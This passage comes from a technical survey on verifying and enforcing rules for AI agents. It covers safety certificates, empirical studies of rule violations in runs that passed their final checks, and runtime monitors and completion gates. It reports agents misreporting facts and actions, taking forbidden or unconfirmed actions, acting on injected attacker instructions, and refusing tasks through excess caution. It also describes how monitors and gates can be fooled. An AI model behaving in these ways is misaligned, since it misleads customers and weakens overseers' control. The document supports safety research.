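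A *reach-avoid certificate* adds the ranking argument to prove that the system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states until then. This combines a final guarantee with a mid-task one. If the goal is "within 0.25", |x| is also a reach-avoid certificate, because it falls by more than 0.025 per step until x reaches the goal.

For systems with random disturbances, a certificate can give a probability. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for systems that move continuously under random noise. It trains a neural network V as the certificate for a given controller, and a valid V proves that the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β. Theorems of this kind typically require that V

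- is never negative,
- is at most 1 in every starting state,
- is at least β in every unsafe state, and
- falls on average, at some minimum rate, until the system reaches the goal.

A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has a chance of at most 1/β of ever reaching β. The minimum rate of decrease rules out runs that continue forever without reaching either the goal or an unsafe state. The guarantee is 95% for β = 20 and 99% for β = 100. It follows from the equations of the system, including its noise, whereas a statistical bound comes from test runs. The 1/β bound also limits false certificates when testers use a running score that starts at 1 and issue a certificate at 20.

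The guarantee has no deadline. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps. Its certificate depends on the step number as well as the state, and gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal within that limit.

Certificates are difficult to find, so researchers train networks to represent them. But a learned certificate proves nothing until someone has checked its conditions at every relevant state. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), for instance, trains a certificate by penalising violations along demonstration runs, and a low penalty on those runs does not establish that the conditions hold at other states.

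One way to check all states is to test many points and prove a limit on how fast the certificate can change between them. Another is to alternate training and verification. The verifier looks for states that break a condition, and training then corrects the certificate there. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the verifier returns regions of such states instead of single points, which produced larger certified regions in less time. In a test with a real vehicle, the verified certificate helped the vehicle avoid obstacles and did not affect normal driving between interventions. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification by using a training penalty that covers entire sets of states, so a penalty of zero proves that the certificate meets its conditions.

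### Size, memory and the environment

These methods have been applied to small networks. The Segway network has two nodes. The spacecraft controller has two hidden layers of 20 nodes, and its certificate has two layers of 30. The York translation accepts networks of any size, but the verifier has to solve the resulting constraints. Forty ReLU nodes can be on or off in 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Verifiers can rule out most of these without examining each one, but the work can grow very quickly as nodes are added.

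Verification also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. In the 2023 version of the York method, verifying the two-input controller takes one query for each pair of intervals. With 100 intervals per input, that is 10,000 queries, and four inputs would take 100 million. Certificates have a similar problem, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* leaves systems with many state variables to future work.

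The York semantics covers fully connected networks with ReLU activations, but Marabou itself supports more types, including the convolutional networks common in image processing. For convolutional networks, the specification may be the bigger obstacle, since no conventional controller defines the correct output for every camera image.

All the closed-loop proofs also need a model of the environment, which in the example was one equation and a limit on the wind. A gust of 0.6 would break the invariant in a single step from x = 1, even with the same network. The wind limit is therefore an assumption of the contract, and the proof covers only runs in which it holds.

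### Why no such proof covers a language-model agent

An obvious candidate invariant for the refund agent's order rule is that any refund on record has an approval on record. Proving that every step preserves it would require showing that the language model never calls the refund tool in any conversation without an approval.

A model that samples its output in the usual way does not meet a contract that forbids refund calls before an approval. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and mathematically, none of these probabilities is zero. If the software samples from them unchanged, any sequence of tokens can occur, including a premature refund call. Developers can discard unlikely tokens or always take the most likely one, but they would then have to prove that the tokens of a refund call never rank high enough to be chosen in any conversation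 without an approval.

A ranking argument has a similar problem. If each case is capped at 20 events, the number of events remaining falls with each one. This proves that the case ends, but not that the agent has sent the confirmation by then.

Recent work on language models therefore proves bounds on probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) notes that researchers generally consider sound verification of these models infeasible because of their size, and presents a verifier for a narrower problem, bounding the probability that the model's response to one prompt satisfies a given property. The verifier explores possible responses and adds up their probabilities. If the responses examined so far that satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.90, and those that violate it have a total of 0.03, the true probability lies between 0.90 and 0.97. This interval is valid whenever the verifier stops,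 and further exploration can only narrow it. With the same computing budget, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sound method based on sampling.

For the refund agent, such a tool could bound the probability that the next message after one particular conversation is a premature refund call. But the order rule covers every conversation that could occur before an approval, and customers can write anything. Each reply from a customer or tool also becomes part of the next prompt, so a bound for a whole case would need a model of what they might reply.

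*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is more theoretical, relating variants of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to well-understood models of computation such as automata. If a faithful and small enough automaton existed for a deployed model, one could combine it with the automaton for an LTLf rule and check all runs together. This would account for the deployed model's behavior, but the proof would still need separate models of the customers and tools.

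## How often agents finish correctly but break the rules on the way

No proof covers a language-model agent's whole task, so evaluators have to look for violations in recorded runs. Several groups have examined runs that passed a final check and found violations in between 1% and 99% of them, depending on the study and the model. The range is this wide mostly because the studies define violations differently.

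### Calls that the tools reject

The most basic definition concerns calls that the environment cannot carry out. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, call a tool call *executable* if the tool is available, the arguments have the right form, every value the call refers to exists, the tool's preconditions hold, and the environment accepts the resulting change. For a run with T calls, they define two measures:

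- The *first-error depth* is the position of the first call that is not executable, or T + 1 if there is no such call.
- The *trajectory executability rate* is the share of runs in which every call is executable.

In one example, an agent has to delete a contact. It first passes the contact's phone number to a tool that requires a stored identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then searches for the contact, gets the identifier, and deletes the contact. The run has three calls and a first-error depth of 1. It passes a final check but does not count as executable, because no later call can remove the invalid one from the run.

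The group tested three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick) with four agent designs on 564 tasks, for a total of 6,768 runs. Two hundred tasks come from BFCL, a benchmark of function calls over several turns, and 200 from ToolSandbox, where the tools share a changing state and the agent talks to a simulated user. The other 164 are the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. A fixed program, rather than a language model, decided whether each call was executable.

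All four designs build on ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. GPT-5.4 achieved these results on BFCL:

| Agent design | Runs with every call executable | Final success | Runs with an invalid call | Of these, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 69% | 61% | 61 | 0 |
| Writes a plan but need not follow it | 78% | 78% | 44 | 0 |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 106 | 93 |
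| Follows a plan that a second model call has checked | 94% | 94% | 12 | 0 |

The last two designs have the same final success rate, but the agent with the unchecked plan made an invalid call in more than half of its runs. The group explains how both facts fit together by splitting final success into two parts:

P(success) = q·s + (1 − q)·r

Here q is the trajectory executability rate, s is the success rate of runs without an invalid call, and r is the success rate of runs with one. For the unchecked plan, q is 0.47 and the overall success rate is 0.94. Since s cannot exceed 1, r must be at least (0.94 − 0.47)/0.53, or about 0.89. The reported value of 0.88 agrees up to rounding. About half of this agent's successes therefore came after an invalid call. With Llama-4 Maverick, the share was 93%. Only 10 of its 200 runs were executable throughout, and all 10 succeeded, as did 138 of the other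 190.

The invalid calls tended to come early. With the unchecked plan, GPT-5.4's first call was invalid in 23% of the BFCL runs. An agent that plans before it has looked anything up may have to guess an identifier, as in the contact example. The checking step tests whether each planned tool exists, whether its arguments fit, and whether an earlier step supplies every value that a later step needs. If the plan fails, the planner revises it, up to a limit of five plans.

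Rezaeian and colleagues assign each first error to one of five causes:

- *Schema*: the tool does not exist, or the arguments have the wrong form.
- *Dependency*: the call refers to a value that is missing, out of date, or of the wrong type.
- *Precondition*: a condition that the tool requires is false.
- *State consistency*: the environment rejects the change.
- *Information*: the agent has not yet obtained something it needs to know.

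If several apply, the group records the first in this order. The paper does not break errors down by cause, so it does not show how many of the 106 runs failed on a malformed argument and how many on a missing precondition.

An invalid call does not always break the shop's rules. If the payment system refuses a refund, no money leaves, and the request never enters the reactive contract's trace. The agent has broken only the refund tool's *require* clause. Conversely, a run can be executable and still break the shop's rules. If the refund tool pays out without checking for an approval, as in Mohammadi's testbed, every call in the refund-first run is executable.

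The BFCL result also depends on the setting. Checking the plan made no clear difference on the airline and retail tasks, where 93% to 95% of GPT-5.4's runs were executable throughout under every design. Of the 164 runs per design, 9 to 12 contained an invalid call, and at most 3 of those runs succeeded. In a separate comparison, the most thorough check changed the executability rate by 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and added about 40,000 tokens and three minutes per task. The group suggests that advance plans may go out of date when a customer keeps adding information, but has not tested this.

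### House rules that code can check

A second definition counts calls that the environment accepts but the written house rules forbid. Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent to 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, which adds telecom support to the airline and retail desks. Their contracts cover the 37 house rules that code can check from the names, arguments and order of the tool calls, but not rules that depend on facts in the database.

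Each model attempted every task four times. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of tasks in which all four attempts reached the correct outcome. The second is the percentage in which all four did so without breaking any of the 37 rules.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 → 0 | 36.0 → 0 | 25.4 → 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 → 46.5 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 19.3 → 12.3 |
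| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 14.0 | 17.5 → 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 → 41.2 | 38.0 → 30.0 | 26.3 → 12.3 |

Claude 3.7's zeros are almost entirely due to one rule. All three desks forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that passed the outcome check. Without that rule, its second numbers rise to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. The remaining rules lower its retail number by less than one percentage point, but in airline they still remove more than a quarter of the tasks that it otherwise solved on every attempt.

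Breaking the same-turn rule is often harmless, as when a customer reads "I'll cancel that now" while the cancellation is under way. But the message can mislead if it reports a result, because the agent has not yet seen whether the call worked. Other violations in the same data are more clearly substantive. In telecom, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the runs that passed.

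Requiring four clean attempts also lowers the figures. If attempts are independent, an agent that follows the rules in 80% of its runs follows them in all four attempts only 41% of the time. A shop can use the four-attempt figure to judge how many kinds of request it can safely hand over to the agent, but it needs the per-run rate to estimate how many customers will encounter a violation.

The same-turn rule also accounts for most of the violations behind an earlier, widely cited figure. *Willful Disobedience* reports at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect τ²-bench score. Its tool, AgentPex, used a language model to judge 424 runs by three models. Of the 723 violations it counted for Claude, 449 were of the same-turn rule. GPT-4.1 broke that rule 29 times and o4-mini never did.

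Some of the other violations depend heavily on how a rule is worded. In 11 cases, Claude did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, including the correct sum "$248 + $259 = $507". In 30 cases, it did not look at the records again after changing them. AgentPex uses a language model to predict the expected steps of a task, so an agent can deviate from them without breaking any written rule. By contrast, o4-mini changed customers' accounts 7 times without the required identity check, which neither of the other models did. Yet o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 for following the workflow, while Claude scored 59.2. A score that mostly reflects frequent, minor violations can rank the agent with the more serious ones first.

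*Willful Disobedience* concludes that developers should separate mandatory rules from advice. Bhardwaj's hard and soft constraints can express this distinction. A shop could make the identity check hard and the calculator rule soft, then count a run as a violation only if it breaks a hard constraint.

### Corrupt success

A third definition also covers what the agent tells people. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas use the term *corrupt success* for a run that the benchmark scores as successful although it fails at least one of six tests:

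- The agent's actions follow the house rules.
- Its statements about the rules are accurate.
- It does what it claims to do, and reports what it does.
- The facts it states match the data it has retrieved.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers the customer's questions, or explains why it does not.

They ran three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times each, with GPT-5 as the judge:

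| Model | Desk | Success rate | Success rate without corrupt successes | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral had more successes than Kimi but fewer without violations, so the stricter count reverses their ranking. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without any violation. The other two models met that stricter standard on at most 6% of tasks at either desk.

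In one of the GPT-5 cases, a customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely claims to be a Gold member. The agent looks up her profile, which lists a regular membership, but then transfers her to a human colleague with a note that calls her a Gold member. The benchmark's final check gives the run full marks because the database is unchanged, which is the correct outcome. The check misses the false note, which may lead the colleague to grant compensation that she is not entitled to.

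Cao and his co-authors read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124 of them. This supports the judge's positive findings but does not show how many violations it missed. They also acknowledge that the count gives every violation equal weight, so a run that misquotes a baggage allowance counts the same as one that takes a payment without consent.

A few cases reveal faults in the benchmark. In one, a simulated customer wants to cancel a ticket, which the rules do not allow. GPT-5 refuses, finds her a new flight, and asks whether it should book. She agrees, but her message also contains the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent cannot make the booking. The benchmark scores the run as a success because the database is unchanged, and would have scored it as a failure if the agent had made the booking she agreed to.

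### What the final check already catches

When the final check is strict, violations may be less common among successful runs than these studies suggest, because the check fails many of the runs that break rules. If the refund agent pays 500 dollars instead of 40, the final database is wrong and the run does not count as a success. The violations that remain among successful runs leave the final state intact. These include steps taken in the wrong order, broken rules of form, and false statements.

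*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) found very few violations of this remaining kind in some airline runs from τ²-bench. Yu checked the agents' database changes against 16 hand-written rules, which require, for example, that the customer confirm each change separately. In two sets of successful runs, 1 of 152 and 10 of 189 contained a violation. Forbidden changes usually leave the database in the wrong state, so nearly all of these runs that passed the final check had also followed the rules. The rate was higher for the model gemma-4-26B, with violations in 17 of 98 successful runs.

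The final check catches less when a task can succeed regardless of what else the agent does. On AgentDojo, an agent can complete the user's task and also carry out an attacker's hidden instruction. In 71 of 570 successful runs there, the agent made a call that Yu's checker would refuse. But 26 of the 71 were not real failures, because the user had asked for the change and the checker was stricter than the task required.

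Looking only at successful runs also leaves out agents that break the rules and then fail. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents a secret string to find and limits what they may do to find it. Of 558 runs that broke these limits, a mechanical check of the submitted result missed 331. In 46 of these, the agent obtained the string through a forbidden action but never submitted it. In the other 285, it broke the limits without obtaining the string. Even a model that was usually too weak to complete the task did this in 16 runs. Such runs would matter to a shop too, since a failed attempt to refund one customer can still expose another customer's data.

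If the rules made the tasks impossible, the violations would reflect the rules more than the agents. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this by giving eight models up to four attempts each at 648 tasks with forbidden tool calls. Of the 644 tasks with usable runs, 86% had at least one successful run without a forbidden call. Agents completed another 35 tasks, or about 5%, only with violations, and no model completed the remaining 54. The agents could therefore comply in most tasks, but they did not do so reliably, since on average only 34% of the attempts at a task succeeded without a forbidden call.

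### Do newer models break fewer rules?

Most of the models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards. The 83% figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the four-attempt figures for τ²-bench cover Claude 3.7 and three OpenAI models from 2025. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 date from later in 2025. The newest model in the four main studies is GPT-5.4, and none of the four studies includes a model released since mid-2026.

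Comparisons within the studies suggest that stronger models break fewer rules. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, 93% to 95% of GPT-5.4's runs had no invalid calls, compared with 79% to 84% for GPT-4.1 and 51% to 60% for Llama-4 Maverick. GPT-5 had the lowest share of corrupt successes. Xiao and colleagues found that the strongest models on SOPBench almost never completed a forbidden action.

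But fewer violations of one kind do not guarantee fewer of another. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 had similar final success rates on the τ³-bench tasks, despite the difference in invalid calls. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, Claude 3.7 had the highest four-attempt success rate of the four models but broke the same-turn rule in nearly every run. Measuring only whether the model can solve the task would miss these violations. GPT-5 still had a 27% share of corrupt successes. Current models may do better, but these studies do not measure by how much.

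### Which part of the contract fails

The violations in these studies differ in what a contract needs in order to express them. Most fall into four groups:

| Failure | Example | Part of the reactive contract | When a monitor can tell | Does the final database show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The agent refunds first and gets the approval afterwards | Pericondition | At the refund | No |
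| Missing precondition | The agent changes an account without ever checking the customer's identity | Pericondition | At the change | Only if the database records the check |
| Open obligation | The customer agrees to a transfer and the agent never makes it | Postcondition | When the session ends | Only if the missing action would have changed the database |
| Unsupported statement | The agent describes a regular member as Gold | Neither, unless a predicate compares the message with the data | At the message, given such a predicate | No |

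The precondition in a "missing precondition" belongs to the tool or the action, not to the agent's own contract. An agent that acts without a required approval breaks its own guarantee, which the refund contract states in both the pericondition and the postcondition.

In the refund example, a wrong order and a missing precondition break the same ordering rule at the same moment. If the approval comes late, the final state looks correct, but if it never comes, a final check can find the gap as long as the database has a field for it.

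An open obligation often begins with a promise. In 7 of the airline runs that Cao and his co-authors read, GPT-5 got the customer's agreement to a transfer or cancellation but did not make the call to carry it out. Because such an obligation fails only when the session ends, evaluators need to check why the session ended before they blame the agent. Of Mistral's 14 errors of this type, 4 occurred because the simulator ended the conversation too early.

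A single run can contain several of these failures. In another airline case, Kimi-K2-Thinking made an unsupported statement when it told a customer that a flight would leave at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 23:00. The customer then asked for the refund on a certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking again. This was a missing precondition, because the house rules require explicit confirmation before such a change. The benchmark's expected outcome happened to use the gift card, and the run passed.

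The same-turn rule belongs to none of the four groups. It is an invariant on single turns, always ¬(message ∧ tool call). In a contract it has the same form as the refund limit, so the logic doesn't show that it is less important.

The studies disagree about which kind of error is most common. *AgentLTL* (2026), which states procedures for tool-using agents in temporal logic, reports that most violations concerned the order of tool calls. It also reports correct answers given without the tool calls needed to support them. The tables by Cao and his co-authors list 178 errors in the 131 airline cases. Of these, 95 were inaccurate statements about rules or data, 50 were actions or decisions against the rules, 22 were mismatches between what the agent said and what it did, and 11 were ignored wishes or unanswered questions.

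Both results can be right, because the studies looked for different things in different runs. Checking tool calls against a specification finds only errors in those calls, while a judge that reads the conversation also finds false statements. τ-bench's final check had already removed runs in which a forbidden action changed the outcome, so false statements made up a larger share of the errors that remained. The mix of errors also varied by model. Inaccurate data made up 28% of Mistral's errors but only 5% of GPT-5's, whose most common error was an action or decision against the rules.

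Under this sorting, a monitor of tool calls that caught every forbidden action and every mismatch between words and actions would have found 72 of the 178 airline errors, or about 40%. The real figure would be lower, because some of the 50 rule violations were offers of compensation that the agent made only in a message. Detecting the other errors requires predicates that compare the agent's messages with the house rules and the retrieved data.

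## Enforcing a contract while the agent runs

The violations in the previous section were found in recorded runs, after the tools had acted. A monitor placed between the policy and its tools can check each call before it runs and refuse any that would break the contract. The policy may still attempt a refund before approval, but the combined system never issues one. The guarantee therefore holds for the policy and the monitor together. The shop can replace the policy with another model and keep the guarantee, but loses it by giving the original policy a payment tool that bypasses the monitor.

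### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of the current run and can respond only by ending that run. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. He showed that such a monitor can enforce safety properties and nothing else, because of three limits:

- It sees a single run, so the rule must be a test of single runs. This excludes equal treatment of two customers.
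- It cannot see the future, and the run may end at any point. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it there, even if a later step would have put things right.
- If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Any run that breaks such a rule has a prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

The order rule and the refund limit qualify, but the duty to confirm doesn't. A run that ended right after (approve, refund 40) would break that duty, so a monitor that can only halt the run would have to do so before the refund. The agent would then never have to confirm a refund because it would never issue one. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one but may forbid acceptable runs.

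A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the event that would complete the violation. For example, "Confirm within an hour of the refund" is a safety property, but the violation occurs when the hour runs out, which a monitor cannot prevent.

The monitor can enforce the rule "no *close* before a confirmation" only in some cases. If closing a case is a tool call, the monitor can refuse it, and the case stays open instead of ending unconfirmed. The monitor can't do this when the session ends because the customer leaves, since there is no tool call to refuse.

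### Inserting and suppressing actions

A monitor with more ways to intervene can enforce more properties. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied *edit automata*, which can insert actions into a program's run and suppress actions the program attempts. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of runs that already obey the rule. They proved that edit automata can enforce safety properties, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

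An edit automaton could enforce the duty to confirm by holding back each refund until the agent tries to send the confirmation, then releasing both in order. If the agent never confirms, no refund goes out, so no confirmation is required. If it does confirm, the shop sees the same events in the same order as it would without the monitor.

This is a poor fit for a language-model agent, which normally waits for the payment system's reply before it confirms. The monitor would have to supply a made-up reply, and the agent would continue the case as if the payment had succeeded, when it might still fail. Insertion is more practical. If the agent tries to close the case without confirming, the monitor can send a standard message with the amount. But if the agent must explain why a claim failed, a simple monitor cannot write the explanation, because the text depends on the case.

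ContrAgent mostly relies on the agent to correct itself. Depending on the contract, ContrAgent blocks a forbidden call, redirects it to a safe alternative, or passes the case to a person. It removes a blocked call from the run it is checking, so a refused refund does not count towards the refund limit. The agent receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the missing step.

When a contract requires a confirmation but sets no deadline, ContrAgent can only remind the agent to send it, and whether the agent complied is decided only when the session ends. If the contract requires the confirmation to be the very next action, ContrAgent can refuse every other call, but it still cannot make the agent send the confirmation.

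### Live enforcement on SOPBench

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent's blocking on SOPBench, whose seven domains include a bank, a hotel and a library. They ran 40 tasks per domain with the model gemini-2.5-flash. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that end with the forbidden action correctly blocked. The figures are means over three trials:

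| Setup | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules and no monitor | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The agent in the first row had not been told the rules, so 32% does not measure disobedience. Putting the rules in the prompt raised safety, but the agent then refused many permitted tasks. This got worse as the procedures grew longer. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while success with ContrAgent was at least 77% at every length.

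The one-point drop in mean success under ContrAgent comes entirely from healthcare, where success fell from 90% to 83%. The agent received the message about the blocked call and could have tried again, but did not.

Safety was 100% in every domain except the university, where it was 83%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gap to the benchmark scoring only outcomes, which made a permitted change the agent made to a target indistinguishable from the forbidden change. If they are right, this is another case where a final check does not show how the agent reached a state.

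With a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The monitor kept the agent within the rules, but finishing the task still depended on the model, and success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%.

The 98% also depends on which violations occur. Gaps in these contracts were more visible in the recorded runs, where the contracts caught 75% of unsafe runs across all models but only 55% for gemini-2.5-flash.

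### When blocking leaves no way forward

The healthcare result is a small example of the drawbacks of enforcement. After a refused call, the policy may be in a situation its training didn't cover, and it may abandon the task or take a worse action.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) compares several monitors on τ²-bench. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks without a monitor, 44.7% with one called AgentSpec, and 35.1% with Bhardwaj's ABC. In all three cases, about 88% of tasks had no violation, so the monitors lowered completion with almost no gain in compliance. On the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec raised GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate from 48% to 60%. Each agent attempted each task once.

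Replaying old runs cannot show what an agent would do after a call is blocked. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the share that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%. But they ended each replay at the first blocked call and counted the attack as stopped, when a live agent might have reached the attacker's goal by another route.

In the worst case, every available action breaks a rule. Reinforcement-learning researchers address this when they design shields, which filter a policy's actions. A shield has to look beyond the next step to ensure that a safe action will always remain.

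Suppose a cart is 9 metres from a wall and moves 3 metres per step. Before each step, it can change its speed by at most 1. If it speeds up to 4, it is 5 metres from the wall after that step. But even braking as hard as it can, it now needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. A monitor that checks only whether the next step causes a collision would allow the acceleration.

A shield can ensure that the policy always has a safe action by calculating the safe states in advance. As in Adalat and colleagues' search for contracts between agents, it starts with all states in which no rule is broken and repeatedly deletes those in which every action could lead outside the remaining set. It then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside the set. The guarantee holds if the starting state is still in the set after the deletions.

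Unlike the cart, a refund agent can usually avoid breaking a safety rule by doing nothing. But it can still run out of permitted ways to finish its task. Suppose the shop adds the rule "after a fraud warning, send the customer no more messages". If a warning arrives and the agent then pays an approved refund, it must send a confirmation that the new rule forbids. ContrAgent would allow the refund because it checks each contract separately. Its conflict test would also miss the problem, because it checks only whether some run can satisfy all the rules, and a run without a warning can.

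A shield that looked ahead would block refunds after a warning. But a warning can also arrive just after a refund, so the shield would have to block all refunds to guarantee that the agent can finish without breaking the contract. It would be better to change the contract, for example by exempting confirmations from the ban on messages.

Shields also need a model of how the environment can respond, which is available for a cart but not for customers. But they have an advantage in training, because a policy that trains with its shield in place, as the policies of Adalat and colleagues did, can learn to work within the restrictions. In the SOPBench test, the monitor was added to a finished model, and Xiao and colleagues name training on the contracts as future work.

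### Checking the plan before the first call

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues developed, looks for dead ends before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph of stages, in which each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a condition, such as "the amount is at most 50". Loops are not allowed. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that

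- every call satisfies its tool's precondition;
- every stage is reachable, and at least one transition is always available until the plan ends;
- every path to an end of the plan obeys the house rules.

For the refund agent, a plan that handles approved amounts up to 50 dollars but has no branch for larger ones fails the second check. A plan that ends after the refund, without the confirmation, fails the third. A monitor that checks only the run so far cannot detect either fault before the agent issues the refund. If a check fails, the model gets a diagnosis and may revise the plan up to eight times.

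The progress check guarantees that the plan reaches an end, but not that the customer gets a refund, because "request denied" is also a permitted end. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. These proofs are stricter than the plan checks in Rezaeian and colleagues' study, where a second model call reviewed the plan.

The agent may still depart from a proven plan, and if the revisions run out, Soteria proceeds with a plan that is only partly proven. A monitor therefore also checks every call during the task. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees which steps of the plan remain. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan, but it would also block harmless calls outside the plan, such as looking up a second reservation at the customer's request.

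Soteria recorded no violations on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models. For rules about forbidden calls, this result is nearly guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same specifications that the evaluation counts. The result is more informative for follow-up duties, such as reading a file back after writing it, because the monitor can only check these when the task ends. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some specifications and added missing ones.

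The proof alone did not prevent all violations. With verified plans but no monitor, 80% of GPT-5.4-mini's airline tasks and 58% of Gemini 3 Flash's were free of violations. Adding the monitor raised both figures to 100%.

It is harder to tell how much the plan helps an agent recover from a block. With Soteria, Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5% when unguarded. But the unguarded agent often failed by being too cautious. In 23 tasks, it gathered the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a person. Much of the gain may therefore come from telling the agent what to do next. He et al. did not test their monitor without a plan.

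In five repeated runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with at most three revisions per plan, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a monitor (18.6% against 30.2%), but it completed more tasks without a violation (18.6% against 11.6%). Soteria also makes conversations more expensive because it writes a new plan at every turn. GPT-5.4-mini's airline tasks cost about four times as much with Soteria as without it.

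### A gate that decides when the task is done

The end of a task needs its own protection because many agent systems treat a task as finished when the agent says so. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) assigns this decision to a *gate*, a separate check whose code the agent may not change. The gate inspects the result without reading the agent's account of it. If the gate rejects the result, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Each verdict goes into a log in which every entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that later edits are detectable.

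Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no task can reach the status "done" without a recorded pass from its gate. In Schneider's terms, the gate enforces a safety property by controlling the event *close*. A gate can therefore enforce the rule "no case closes as done without a confirmation", though a case without a confirmation may still end as a failure.

They also prove a limit on the number of attempts when a task has several stages and a failed stage can send work back to an earlier one. If stage v may make m_v attempts, and the whole task allows R such repairs, then

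total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of all m_v)

Suppose approval is allowed two attempts, and payment and confirmation three each, for a total of eight. With one repair, the total is at most 2 × 8 = 16. The repair limit must apply to the whole task. If each stage had its own limit, and each repair restored it, two stages could send work back to each other forever.

The gate does not protect the middle of the task. The theory assumes that the agent can change only its working files, so a rejected attempt wastes only time and computing. But a refund changes things outside those files. If the agent pays 40 dollars, forgets the confirmation and starts again, the second attempt may pay another 40. Such tasks need a monitor on the payment tool as well as the gate.

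The three systems respond differently to the same faults in the refund agent:

| Agent's behaviour | ContrAgent | Soteria | Bounded Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to refund before approval | Blocks the call | Rejects a plan that does this, and blocks the call if the agent departs from its plan | Can reject the result only after the money has left |
| Tries to finish without confirming | Reminds the agent, then reports a failure | Rejects a plan that does this, and checks again at the end | Withholds "done" and allows another attempt |
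| Keeps asking for the order number | Acts only if a rule limits the calls | Plans cannot contain loops, but the agent may depart from its plan | Ends the task when its time limit runs out |

The proof about "done" shows only that the gate passed the result, not that the gate was right to pass it. One common fault is a check that passes when the thing it checks is missing. For example, "Every refund on record has an approval on record" passes if the agent deletes the refund record. Another is a check that relies on a value supplied by the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faulty gates in their own catalogue, in code that had passed review and shipped.

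To measure the remaining errors, they damaged correct results and counted how many the gates still accepted. The repaired gates accepted none of 209 damaged results, but the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs. Without further changes, the gates accepted 23.3% of results damaged in new ways.

Retries make such errors more serious. If a gate wrongly accepts 23.3% of bad results and an agent submits three different bad results, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.767³, or about 55%, assuming their chances of acceptance are independent. Resubmitting an identical result to a deterministic gate does not add to this risk, but revising the work after each rejection does, because the gate may wrongly accept the new version.
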